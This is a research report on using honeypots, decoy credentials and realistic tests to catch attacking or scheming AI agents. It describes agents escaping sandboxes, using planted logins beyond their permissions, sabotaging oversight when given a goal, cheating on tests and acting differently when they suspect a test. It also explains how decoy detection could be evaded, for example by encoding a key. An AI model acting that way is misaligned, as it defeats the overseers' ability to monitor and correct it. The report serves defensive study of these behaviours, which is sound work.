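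The text probably stopped the agents. The clean account had neither the text nor a decoy, so the decoy alone could have made some of the difference. This is unlikely, because nearly every run in the October study achieved an objective with ordinary decoys present.

It is less clear how long the method will work. According to Tracebit, a text that stops a model in a short exchange mostly fails in the middle of an attack, when the model has already read tens of thousands of words and word fragments. The company had to discard most of its candidate texts, and different models needed different ones. It had not tested models with their guardrails removed. Thinkst, a competitor, expects real attackers to use such models and therefore doubts that these triggers are a long-term solution.

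A context bomb can also disrupt the owner's agents if they read the entry containing it. Tracebit suggests choosing text that affects only models the owner doesn't use.

### Decoys on the open internet

Decoys on the internet attract agents sent by other people, unlike tests on a company's range, where the company gives the agents their orders. In 2024 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, set up a decoy server called the LLM Agent Honeypot. Its replies contained hidden instructions that a language model might follow and an ordinary script would ignore. Palisade found only a handful of likely AI agents among a very large number of attacks.

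GreyNoise, a company that tracks internet scanning, put several decoy tool servers online, including one with a deliberately exposed key. mbgsec's *What GreyNoise Learned from Deploying MCP Honeypots* (2025) reports that GreyNoise saw no attacks aimed specifically at such servers.

Attackers targeted AI systems much more often during 2026. Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026) reports that AWS's MadPot decoys recorded about 680,000 attempts to exploit AI software in the first quarter and 6.2 million in the third. Half of all new AI decoys now receive their first attack within 107 minutes, down from 19.5 hours two years earlier. These figures don't distinguish attacks by AI agents from attacks by people or scripts. Boursorama's *Cyberattaques : les IA des entreprises, nouvelle cible privilégiée des pirates, selon AWS* notes that they count attempts, not damage.

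The visitor that stole decoy credentials from a MadPot tool server looks more like an agent. After testing the credentials, it mapped the fake account, requested a key to Amazon's language models and tried five ways to copy the fake data out. According to Computertrends, about a quarter of the visitor's actions came within half a second of the previous one, and its longest pauses, of 30 to 68 seconds, came when it changed strategy. A fixed script could have acted as quickly, but it would not have paused to change strategy.

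Speed alone doesn't show that an attacker is an AI agent. The thief who tried to run one of Amazon's language models with decoy keys, ten seconds after stealing them, was as fast as the MadPot visitor. But *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot* (hrbrmstr, 2026) found that the thief was running a single script from six rented machines. The script worked through a fixed list of places where developers keep their keys, and it disguised its requests as traffic from AI companies' web crawlers. A defender who trusted the speed or the crawler names could easily have mistaken the script for an AI agent.

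The best evidence of real agents at work comes from a mistake by their operators that exposed the agents' working memory. According to Amazon's CJ Moses, criminals' ARTEX agents sent it in requests to MadPot sensors from October 3 to November 5, 2026. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* explains that the sensors were posing as services that give access to language models. An agent usually sends its instructions and recent history with each request to a model, so whoever runs the service can read them.

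The records showed agents stealing keys to AI services, checking that they worked and adding them to a shared pool, which gave access to the language models that searched for more keys. The operators had told the agents to test each stolen credential and grade it by whether it worked and what it could reach.

A person may be directing a captured agent. In a case from Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction*, an attacker used hijacked AI infrastructure to run an agent called Strix against a French online shop. Its instructions were to continue for more than 2,000 steps without asking permission, but repeated commands to retry suggest that a person was steering it.

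Records from internet honeypots show that some real AI agents fall for decoys, but they can't show what share do. An agent that recognises a honeypot and leaves looks much like any other brief visitor, and one that recognises it from a list of known honeypots may never connect.

### Would a scheming agent do the same?

Most of these results come from companies with a commercial interest in them. Tracebit built the range, planted the decoys, wrote the agents' instructions and scored the runs. In July it told its customers that it was releasing products based on both of its research findings. In October it excluded refusals and technical failures from its results, which is defensible but can change the percentages. These are reasons for some caution about the exact figures. The general finding is more secure, because agents with no connection to Tracebit also took decoys on the open internet.

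However, this finding is about attackers. In the July study, Tracebit told its agents to act as red-teamers, explore the whole environment and do as much as they could without destroying anything. A stray key is an obvious thing for such an agent to try, because it might give access and the agent loses almost nothing if it is a decoy.

A prompt injection could put a developer's own agent in much the same position as an attacking agent. If the hidden instructions tell it to find and send out credentials, it has the same task as an attacker and will probably go about it in similar ways, so the tests should be a reasonable guide to its behavior.

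A scheming agent would have different incentives, because its developer may shut it down or retrain it if it trips a decoy. Even a small chance that a key is bait could deter it. It also may not need the key, since its work may already give it access to what it wants. Tracebit expects that it will be very difficult to train models that attack effectively but don't fall for deception, because attackers have to explore unfamiliar environments and follow promising leads. But an agent that works in the same code and accounts every day has less to explore.

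The July study suggests that trying to be stealthy may not be enough for a scheming agent to avoid detection. The agents were instructed to be stealthy where possible, yet none completed an attack without raising an alert. But they faced no penalty for detection, and Tracebit hadn't told them about the decoys. An agent that knows its developer uses honeypots and has something to lose if caught might be much more careful.

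## What have traps shown about developers' own agents?

Developers usually give their own agents routine jobs and don't ask them to break in anywhere. The most detailed evidence on how such agents treat bait comes from Siren, the Anthropic test that leaves something useful outside a weakened sandbox. Siren makes escape easy and measures how often models choose it. UK AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* introduces SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark that tests whether agents can break out at all.

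### How Siren works

Anthropic built 26 sandboxes with five common isolation tools. The tools range from lightweight Linux namespaces, which give a program its own restricted view of a shared machine, to heavier virtual machines, which behave like separate computers. Each sandbox has a configuration mistake or a publicly known vulnerability. According to Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*, the researchers made these flaws easy to find so that the result would depend only on whether Claude chose to exploit them.

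In Anthropic's tests, the agent receives an ordinary maintenance job, and a file, login or imitation web service that would help with it is placed outside the sandbox. An agent that stays inside the sandbox cannot finish some of these jobs. The scenarios contain "tempters", such as a deadline, a warning about the cost of failure or a request to search thoroughly. Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) explains that Anthropic used Claude to write and test these texts, and that AI judges rejected any that were unrealistic or gave permission to leave.

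The combinations came to more than 1,700 fixed scenarios, so every model faced the same ones. Anthropic ran six models: Claude Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku versions of Claude 5.5. It ran them without its product safeguards to measure the behaviour of the models themselves.

Siren uses working sandboxes and fake web services. An agent that exploits the flaw does escape, but only into a sealed outer sandbox, where it finds the fake services. The press often calls Siren a simulation, and Slashdot's *Anthropic Created a Honeypot To Lure AI Agents Into Misbehaving* (2026) quotes a Wired report that describes "realistic simulations", but only the web services are simulated. An agent that looks closely at one of them may realise it is fake, which could reveal the test however convincing the sandbox was.

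### Looking outside and misusing the bait

Siren records whether a model looked outside the sandbox or tried to reach something there, whether it used the bait, and whether it used the bait in a way that no reasonable reading of the scenario allows. Anthropic calls the last behavior "misaligned use".

Suppose an agent has to repair a failed backup and doesn't have the password. If it lists the files on the host, the machine that runs the sandbox, it has reached outside the sandbox. If it then logs in with a colleague's password that was planted there, it has used the bait. Whether using the password is misaligned depends on whether the agent's instructions could reasonably be read as allowing it.

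O'Rahilly and Kaviani report that four recent Claude models, the three Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2, reached outside in 21% to 32% of the scenarios. Misaligned use was much rarer in these models, at 0.6% to 1.6%. The rate was 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5. Across 1,700 scenarios, that is about 10 to 27 cases for each of the four recent models and nearly 440 for Mythos 5.

Several news reports confuse these figures. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic Siren* gives 0.6% to 1.6% as the share of cases in which the Claude 5.5 models left the sandbox, while *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* (2026) gives the same range as the share in which the newer models tried to leave. The correct figure is at least 13 times higher. 杨 (2026) correctly notes in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* that the low percentages cover only the most serious category.

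The 21% to 32% figure includes agents that only looked at the bait, so treating it as a rate of misconduct would be just as wrong. A developer who relied on decoy AWS keys would detect only agents that used the keys, and would have to judge from each agent's record whether that use was misaligned.

*Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports results from a separate escape test with more than 1,800 scenarios. Mythos 5 used outside material in 39% of them, Sonnet 5.5 in 5.1%, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. So the improvement between generations isn't limited to Siren's scenarios.

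In a typical case of misaligned use, Clubic reports, the agent finds a login it wasn't given and runs a command with it, convinced that its task allows this. The researchers interpret this as the model putting its task ahead of security. Such an agent is openly pursuing the user's goal with unauthorized access, rather than scheming. The distinction affects the remedy, because an agent that misjudges its permissions may respond to a clearer statement of them.

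### Why do newer models misuse less?

According to Infobae, Anthropic credits its training with part of the improvement but doesn't think it is enough to explain the result for Mythos 5.2. The company had added examples of respecting boundaries to the models' training data and similar scenarios to their reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. Mythos 5.2's use of outside material did fall during reinforcement learning.

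Another possible explanation is that newer models are better at spotting a test. In their reasoning, the four recent models raised the possibility that they were being tested in 43% to 67% of scenarios, with Sonnet 5.5 the highest, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older models. The models that misused the bait least were also the most suspicious. Anthropic doesn't know whether suspicion made them careful or whether training produced both traits.

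Voiced suspicion can't explain the whole difference, however. Even the most suspicious model voiced no suspicion in a third of the scenarios. If a model had the highest misuse rate of the recent models, 1.6%, and all of its misuse fell within that third, its rate there would still be just under 5%, well below the overall rates of both older models. But a model may suspect a test without writing so in its reasoning, which this calculation can't rule out.

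Suspecting that a situation is staged may not make Claude more careful. O'Rahilly has said that in other Anthropic experiments, Claude sometimes followed restrictions better when it believed a situation was real.

### Vague permission and pressure

How often models reached outside depended heavily on the wording of their instructions, but little on pressure. Faisal reports that removing deadlines and cost warnings changed the rate by at most six percentage points. When Anthropic removed passages that gave the agent wide powers over its machine or asked for a thorough search and a list of the places searched, the rate fell by 23 to 26 points for five of the six models.

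This weakens the case for treating every attempt at access as a fault. Anthropic had discarded texts that allowed the agent to leave its assigned area, but an agent with broad authority over a machine could reasonably be unsure whether nearby files are off limits. An agent that has to list everywhere it looked also has a reason to look in more places. An alarm from a live decoy is therefore weaker evidence of misbehavior when the agent's instructions are broad.

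### Rules, reporting tools and command checks

Anthropic's simplest remedy was to describe the sandbox in the agent's instructions and add six rules. The rules forbid the agent from reading the host's files outside its workspace, using credentials unrelated to the task, or sending data to unlisted destinations. They also require it to stop and say so when it needs something it hasn't been given. With these instructions, the six models reached outside the sandbox 68% to 96% less often. The recent models still did so in about 2% of scenarios or fewer, and Mythos 5 did so in nearly a quarter.

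The figure for Mythos 5 also gives a rough idea of how it behaved without the rules. The smallest reduction was 68%, so Mythos 5 must have originally reached outside in about 70% of scenarios or more. It misused the bait in between a quarter and a little over a third of those cases. The recent models reached outside less often, and when they did, they misused the bait in only 2% to 8% of cases by the same calculation.

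Clear rules should also make live decoys more informative. Such rules remove most innocent exploration, and an agent that uses a stray key after reading a rule against doing so can't plausibly have thought it was allowed.

Anthropic also gave models a tool for reporting a flaw to the people who run the sandbox. This gave an agent that found a flaw an option besides exploiting it or giving up on the part of the job that required it. With the tool, the rate at which models reached outside the sandbox fell by 7 to 33 percentage points. A second tool let the agent see whether another model had already reported the flaw. With both tools, Clubic reports, the recent models reached outside in 1.1% to 10% of scenarios. The rules alone therefore worked at least as well for some of these models, and they are easier to add.

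The third measure was auto mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code in which a second model checks whether actions fit the user's request before they run. When Anthropic replayed the episodes of misaligned use, the check blocked the first command aimed at the bait in 96% to 100% of them. These figures probably overstate how well the check works, because Anthropic had tuned it on the same episodes. The replay also covered only shell commands, and some of Claude Code's tools, including those that read files, bypass the check.

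With all three measures in place, models reached outside the sandbox in 0% to 3.7% of scenarios. Misaligned use fell to zero for five models and to 0.1%, or one or two scenarios, for Mythos 5. But for two of the models, the completion rate on jobs that an agent could finish inside the sandbox fell by about nine percentage points.

Anthropic cautions that Siren's rates don't estimate how often agents escape in real use, because it designed the scenarios to be tempting. The rates are better suited to comparing models. Since Haiku 5.5, Anthropic has included Siren results in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, and it uses the results in release decisions. This gives its developers a reason to improve the score. If their training scenarios come to resemble Siren too closely, the score could improve faster than the models' behaviour elsewhere.

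### Models with a planted goal

Siren gives its models no goal beyond the user's task, so it is not well suited to studying scheming. In *AutoHoney*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, researchers supplied the goal themselves. They used an automated system to create honeypots in four codebases of software in actual use. Each honeypot gives an agent an opportunity to act on a misaligned goal. For example, an agent tidying up code might get the chance to sabotage a mechanism that people use to oversee it.

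The researchers introduced the conflicting goal through the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a task), planted documentation, or cues in the code. They call the result a "prompted model organism", after the organisms biologists keep to study a trait. They then varied the conditions one at a time and compared several leading models.

Models schemed much more when they had such a goal. The intensity of the threat and the scope of the task also strongly predicted how often they schemed. Urgency had a limited effect, which fits Siren's result for deadlines, although the two tests count different kinds of misbehaviour. The content of the goal mattered less than having one. Models schemed substantially for goals as different as environmental advocacy, library funding and the promotion of mechanical pencils.

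The researchers gave the model the goal of promoting mechanical pencils, so a model that sabotages code to promote them may be doing little more than following its prompt. That is a good reason not to read these results as evidence of models' own goals. The experiments help show which conditions bring out scheming once a model has a goal, but they can't show how often a model would scheme without one.

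These results may be more directly relevant to prompt injection. An agent that picks up a strange goal from a project's documentation is in much the same position whether a researcher or an attacker planted it. If planted documentation changes behaviour as effectively as a system prompt, an attacker who can edit a README file might get an agent to pursue the attacker's goal and hide that it is doing so.

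Earlier tests of scheming mostly used artificial settings. Real code removes one source of artificiality because it has the untidiness and volume of a working project, which would take a lot of work to invent. But a trap that uses real code isn't necessarily live, since researchers can copy a production codebase into a sandbox, where sabotage affects nobody.

Recognising the test usually reduced scheming in these experiments, but sometimes models identified the test and took the bait anyway. *testing gemini models for scheming tendencies* suggests one reason, attributing much of the sabotage it found in Google's Gemini models to excessive role-playing. When Gemini decides that a scenario is fictional, it tends to play along, and in a test of misalignment it may act as a misaligned AI. Suspicion would then increase misbehaviour in the test, and that misbehaviour would reveal little about how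 the model behaves in real work.

Sabotage rates in the Gemini tests reached 8% when a red-teaming auditor was involved. The other main cause was excessive goal-seeking, in which Gemini broke constraints that its instructions only implied in order to reach a goal. This closely resembles the typical misuse in Siren. The tendency seemed stronger in more capable Gemini models, whereas newer Claude models misused Siren's bait less. Anthropic's training on boundaries may explain some of that difference, but the tests differ too much to tell.

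Google DeepMind has also built honeypots out of coding tasks. *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity* describes them as a test of whether a model will pursue instrumental goals when it has the chance. Instrumental goals, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, are ones that would help with almost any other aim.

### Overstepping in real work

Developers now give agents enough access to do serious damage if they overstep. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says the company now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused outright to do a year earlier. The article divides the risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage one could do. Better training and safeguards have reduced the likelihood, but the possible damage grows as agents become more capable and get more access. A test like Siren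 measures something close to the likelihood, but not the possible damage, which depends on what an agent can reach in its actual job.

System cards also describe overstepping in other settings. Futurism reports on several incidents in the card for Claude Mythos Preview in which Anthropic's researchers judged the model's behaviour "reckless", meaning that it seemed to ignore explicit or common-sense safety constraints. The incidents involved an earlier version of the model with weaker safeguards. In one test, a simulated user told the model to try to escape from a sandbox. Because the model was told to do this, an escape would be evidence of its skill, and only actions beyond the instructions would be evidence of its judgement.

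Clubic also recalls that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Neither case began with a planted credential, but both show why a developer might want an alarm inside the systems an agent works in, as well as a test before release.

### Stopping an agent with a decoy

Anthropic's work on honeytokens is meant for this situation. On August 5, 2026, the company released inference hooks for Claude Enterprise, its product for organisations. *Claude Enterprise Inference Hooks* (Levi, 2026) describes a hook as a checkpoint where an organisation can allow or deny each request before the model runs. Anthropic presented hooks as a way to prevent data leaks, but Levi points out that they can enforce other rules too. In December, the company's Frontier Red Team showed how hooks and honeytokens together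 can detect and stop an agent.

Teleskope's *claude inference hooks* explains that prompts and tool results pass through the organisation's own security server before they reach Claude. An agent sends the result of each step to its model and waits for the model to choose the next one, so the server can stop the agent by denying that request.

Decoys also avoid one of the main difficulties with hooks. Teleskope warns that the protection hooks offer depends on how fast and accurate an organisation's classifier is on new text. But an organisation that plants a decoy key knows exactly what it looks like, so the server only has to search for it.

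If an agent prints the contents of credentials.legacy, the command runs on the developer's machine and its output, including the decoy key, is sent to Claude. The server finds the key and denies the request. The run stops before the model sees the key, so the model can't try it.

Reading the decoy is enough to set it off, so an agent that prints every file in a folder would have its run stopped even if it wasn't looking for credentials. The organisation could instead wait until someone uses the key and then deny the agent's next request. That would spare agents that only read the file, but an agent that used the key would be stopped only after trying it. The organisation would also need a fast alert, and a separate token for each run so that the server can identify which one to stop.

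A hook can still work after a sandbox has failed. An agent that escapes can run commands where its developer never intended, but it still needs the model to decide which commands to run. The server can deny its requests to the model as long as they go through the organisation's Claude Enterprise account.

Many requests bypass the hooks, which, according to Teleskope, don't inspect direct traffic to Anthropic's API or to Claude models on Amazon Bedrock and Google Vertex. A company that builds its own agents on any of these would need another way to stop them. The hooks also don't inspect the model's responses. If Claude writes a command that contains a decoy key, the server can't detect the key until the command has run and its output comes back. A simple search would also miss a key that the agent had encoded or compressed before printing it, so an agent that knew about the hook could read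 a decoy undetected.

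## Does a real setting convince a model better than a simulated one?

Siren's sandboxes are working systems, yet the recent Claude models often suspected they were being tested. There is still a good argument that real machines should help convince a model that the setting is real.

When an agent lists a folder in a simulation, another model has to make up the files, their sizes and the dates they were last changed. If the agent then asks for the project's history, the dates have to match. A set of tests that took 40 seconds the first time shouldn't finish instantly the second time, and a program that needs a missing file should fail with the right error. Over a long session, the simulator has to keep hundreds of such details consistent. A real machine produces them just by running, and they agree because the same events caused them.

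Simulators can make mistakes that reveal a test. Souly and colleagues built their tests on Petri, an open-source tool in which one model, the auditor, plays the user and invents the results of the tested model's commands. Without enough guidance, the auditor sometimes defined suspiciously convenient tools or returned obviously fake results. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that inconsistent tool results can reveal a test to the model even when the test starts from a real conversation.

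### How suspicion distorts a result

Suppose an agent never takes a stray key when it suspects a test, but takes it in 10% of the runs where it suspects nothing. If it suspects a test in 60% of honeypot runs, it will take the key in 4% of honeypot runs overall. In real work, where the agent is rarely suspicious, the rate would be close to 10%.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, write that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. In a recent example from *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a sentence to the start of a honeypot's instructions telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only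 from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on a single environment, and peralice calls it tentative, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Suspicion can also make a model look worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how OpenAI's agents behaved in a safety test and in similar situations in real use. The test measured whether agents respect warnings they come across while working. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae. They voiced suspicion in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of runs in real use.

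However, telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Success depended on what the model thought the evaluation was for. When models correctly guessed that they were supposed to respect warnings, they succeeded in 61.3% of attempts. When they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, they succeeded in 22.8%, presumably because they took the warning for an attack. The test cases only approximately matched real ones, but an agent in a honeypot could make the same mistake. If it found a decoy key beside a notice forbidding the key's use, it might decide that the notice was a prompt injection and ignore it.

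Unrealistic tests may also make models misbehave more. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan et al., 2026) cites tests of Gemini agents in which more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave cut measured sabotage to near zero. In *AutoHoney*, by contrast, awareness of being tested usually suppressed scheming. A developer therefore can't correct for a model's suspicion by assuming that the true rate of misbehaviour is always higher than the measured rate.

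### What gives a test away

Researchers began measuring this systematically in 2025, with honeypots in mind. *Do models know when they are being evaluated?* (2025) had three researchers rate how real 198 chats and agent sessions looked, and asked several models about the same material using 162 wordings of the question. For GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the correlation with the human ratings was about 0.6 on chats and 0.8 on agent sessions, where 1 would be perfect agreement. These figures are rough because the human raters often disagreed.

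Simplified tools and generic names such as "/testbed/" made an agent session look less real to the models, while requirements that changed halfway through and some back-and-forth with the user made it look more real. Using a working machine with a real project on it would fix the tools and names, but it wouldn't provide the changing requirements or the conversation with a user.

Igor Ivanov then tried to repair an existing test. *It’s hard to make scheming evals look realistic for LLMs* (2025) describes his work on scenarios from Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming. In a typical scenario, an agent with one goal finds a company memo showing that management wants something else. The agent also learns that a monitoring system will shut it down if it disobeys, and that it can edit the file that controls the monitoring.

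Ivanov asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the probability that each scenario was an evaluation. Its answers ranged from 0.90 to 0.98, while its answers for real prompts were mostly between 0.10 and 0.35. He then had Claude rewrite the scenarios to remove the details it had flagged but keep the conflict and the monitoring. The probabilities did not change, even after several rounds of rewriting.

| Reason Claude gave for suspecting a test | How often | Would a real machine help? |
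|---|---|---|
| Later instructions contradict the original ones | 97% | No |
| Explicit threats to the AI | 89% | No |
| Monitoring tools and suspicious technical details | 83% | Partly |
| Documents and emails embedded in the prompt | 74% | Yes, if the agent finds them in a mailbox or folder |
| The scenario looks like a deliberate alignment test | 69% | No |
| Resemblance to a prompt injection or jailbreak | 54% | No |
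| Sensitive internal messages | 49% | Partly |
| File paths that seem designed to test for leaks | 43% | Yes |
| Artificial ethical dilemma | 37% | No |
| Everything needed for a perfect test is present | 31% | Partly, by adding clutter |

The last column is a judgement about each reason, since Ivanov worked only with text. By that judgement, the two most common reasons would still apply on real hardware, because an agent that is given a threat and a convenient way to avoid it has grounds for suspicion on any machine.

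Ivanov also doubled the length of the prompts twice, added another change of goal, softened the dilemma, and inserted jargon and typos. Together, these changes lowered the probability to between 0.80 and 0.90. More rewriting lowered it to about 0.75 to 0.80 but changed the scenarios too much for them to work as tests.

Readers of the post raised some useful objections. One, who had worked on a similar project, had found that recent Claude models tend to jump between high and low estimates, so a small drop near the top might be real progress. Another pointed out that asking a model whether it is in a test is a strong hint. A third suggested that models may treat any high-stakes dilemma as a test, which is a fairly accurate rule at present. Ivanov replied that this fitted the results, and that Claude began to accept the scenarios as real when the rewrites didn't have to preserve the conflict.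 He gave no figures, but the reply is informative because only the situation had changed and the setting was as artificial as before.

### The realism win rate

*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026), a paper from the Anthropic Fellows Program, which funds outside researchers, used a better measure. The researchers had found that models sometimes confidently label real sessions as tests. So they showed a judge model two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and asked which looked more realistic, rather than asking about one transcript at a time.

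The realism win rate is the share of comparisons between an audit and a real transcript in which the judge ranks the audit as more realistic. If the judge compares an audit with 25 real transcripts and ranks the audit higher five times, the win rate is 20%. A rate of 50% would mean the judge did no better than guessing.

The researchers used two sets of real transcripts. One contained 25 of Kissane's own Claude Code sessions. The other mixed 10 coding sessions with 20 chats in which people made harmful requests or were in unusual or vulnerable situations. The mixed set made it harder for the judge to succeed by always picking whichever transcript was stranger as the test.

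In the main experiment, an auditor asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to fix a bug without changing the project's tests. One test contained a condition that no correct code could meet, so the model could either admit this or cheat, for example by editing the test. There were five such tasks, each audited ten times. In one version, the auditor invented everything. In another, it could draw on a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases, including one with a real bug in the plotting program Matplotlib. With the library, the average win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, and the model cheated about as often as it did without it.

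Realism rose substantially even though the auditor still made up the results of the model's commands instead of running them on a real machine. Much of what makes a setting convincing is evidently material that a developer can easily copy from real work. But the judge still identified the audit about two times in three. With the real material, it complained much less often that the audit was "too clean", but slightly more often about inconsistent tool results. Kissane and colleagues think the richer environments were harder for the auditor to keep track of, a problem that a real machine should solve.

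The unchanged cheating rate is harder to interpret. Sonnet 4.5 may cheat at the same rate whether or not it suspects a test, in which case more realism would do little to improve measurements of this behaviour. Or a model may change its behaviour only when it is almost certain whether it is being tested, as the researchers suggest, and these audits may never have made Sonnet 4.5 that certain. With only 50 audits in each condition, the experiment could also easily have missed a true difference of 10 or 15 percentage points. An older model, Sonnet 3.7, cheated slightly more in the realistic audits, but the margin of error was wide. It would be unwise to assume that realism makes no difference to newer models, given how sharply Fable 5.2 reacted to a single sentence.

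Real material raised the win rate much less in a more unusual scenario, where an agent learns that a new version will replace it and has the chance to prevent its own shutdown. With the real prompts, tools and code, the win rate was near 0%. Rewriting the scenario to be more detailed and plausible raised it to 15.0%, and adding the real material to the rewritten scenario raised it only to 19.3%.

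Even when the judge compared only real transcripts, it consistently rated those with harmful requests as less realistic than ordinary coding sessions. So a trap could run on entirely real infrastructure and still look staged if the situation were odd enough.

### Newer models are harder to convince

Souly and colleagues separated suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment. They took records of their own institute's work with Claude Code, had a model summarise each task, and ran the same tasks in a simulation modelled on Claude Code. Since the tasks matched, any difference had to come from the environment. The models did little better than chance at telling the real sessions from the simulated ones, and the best, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. The models could still recognise the sabotage scenarios, often because the stakes were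 unusually high.

These results, published in April 2026, suggested that a good simulation was enough for ordinary tasks, but by September that conclusion looked less certain. Ahlqvist and colleagues measured win rates for newer models, each acting as the judge of its own audits, and tried two ways of raising them.

The first method was to have the auditor draft several versions of each message or tool result. A copy of the tested model criticised them, and the most realistic version went into the audit. The second method was to run the tested model inside software that developers use, such as Claude Code, and intercept its traffic. The model then had the real system prompt and tool definitions, but the auditor still supplied the tool results.

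| Tested model | Standard audits | With revision | Standard coding audits | With real agent software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Real agent software helped Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, but the gains for the other two models could be due to chance. The software also left voiced suspicion roughly unchanged. Revision reduced voiced suspicion but made the audits drift from their purpose, because the most realistic next step often leads away from the trap.

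These coding audits mostly involved high-stakes situations, which could explain the low rates. The researchers therefore recreated 50 real Claude Code tasks and compared each recreation with the original session. Even with the better of the two methods, the win rate for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 stayed below 20%, meaning these models could pick out the simulation more than 80% of the time, although the task was the same. The comparison with the earlier 62% is loose because the studies used different prompts and transcripts, but it suggests that newer models can recognise a simulated environment even when the task gives them no reason for suspicion. This is probably the best evidence for moving to real machines, though it is indirect because no model in the experiment was given one.

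Win rates may overstate how often models notice a simulation in practice, because a model that can spot one when asked to compare two transcripts won't necessarily think about the question while repairing a bug. Ahlqvist and colleagues treat the win rate as close to an upper bound on evaluation awareness, and how often models voice suspicion as a lower bound.

OpenAI has also found that each generation of its models is better at detecting tests, Infobae reports, so an environment that looked realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones in a few months. A developer who relies on simulation will have to keep improving it. A real machine would need less of this work, at least for its files, errors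 and delays.

### Tests built from real use

The main alternative to building a convincing setting is to start from a real one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes conversations between users and an existing model, removes identifying information, and cuts each one off after a message from the user. The new model then writes the next reply. Other models grade the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the company uses the rates to forecast how often each kind will occur after release.

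Replaying real conversations largely solves the problem of suspicion in chats. When asked to classify transcripts, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as evaluations, but only 5.38% of real conversations. Replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real ones on this and two other measures of awareness. In alignment tests, GPT-5.2 reasoned about how someone might be overseeing or grading it in 62% to 76% of samples, compared with 0.12% in real use.

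When the rate of a type of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release, the replays predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4 they did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. The worst error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay and the real environment.

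Those differences are much larger when an agent can act. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, each depending on files, servers and accounts that have changed since the original session. Once the new model does something the old one didn't, the record doesn't show what result it would have received. OpenAI can't safely connect the model to the live systems, because it might leak data or damage something, which is the behavior the test is meant to predict.

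OpenAI's solution is to run part of the simulation on a real machine. In an experiment with about 120,000 sessions from its employees' use of the coding agent Codex, another model simulated the tool results. That model could consult the original session and a database of past results, run commands on a copy of the code as it had stood at the time, and use read-only access to network services. Without these resources, a judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one in 11.6% of pairs. With all of them, the figure was 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

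This result looks much better than the rates below 20% for recreated Claude Code tasks, but the judge's job was harder. Both transcripts in a pair began with the same real session and differed only in the final turn, so the simulator had far less to invent. The researchers also improved the simulator over eight rounds and used only sessions for which they had the complete code. Still, the result suggests that a developer can run the parts of an environment that are safe to copy and simulate the rest.

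Replayed sessions are also limited as honeypots because they contain only the temptations that happened to arise, so rare dangers may not appear at all. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of one million has about a 10% chance of including it. OpenAI itself considers traditional tests better for severe but uncommon dangers.

A developer can combine the two approaches by adding the temptation to real material. According to Ahlqvist and colleagues, Ivanov and David Africa have since built a test called LURE that replays a real agent session and adds the evaluation at the end. It came close to the realism of genuine user conversations. OpenAI also built evaluations from real failures, after incidents with a model designed for long tasks led it to pause the model's internal use. Improvements on those evaluations carried over to safer behaviour once the model was back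 in use. Such incidents provide tasks and temptations that are known to occur in practice, so developers don't have to invent them.

### The machine, the task and the bait

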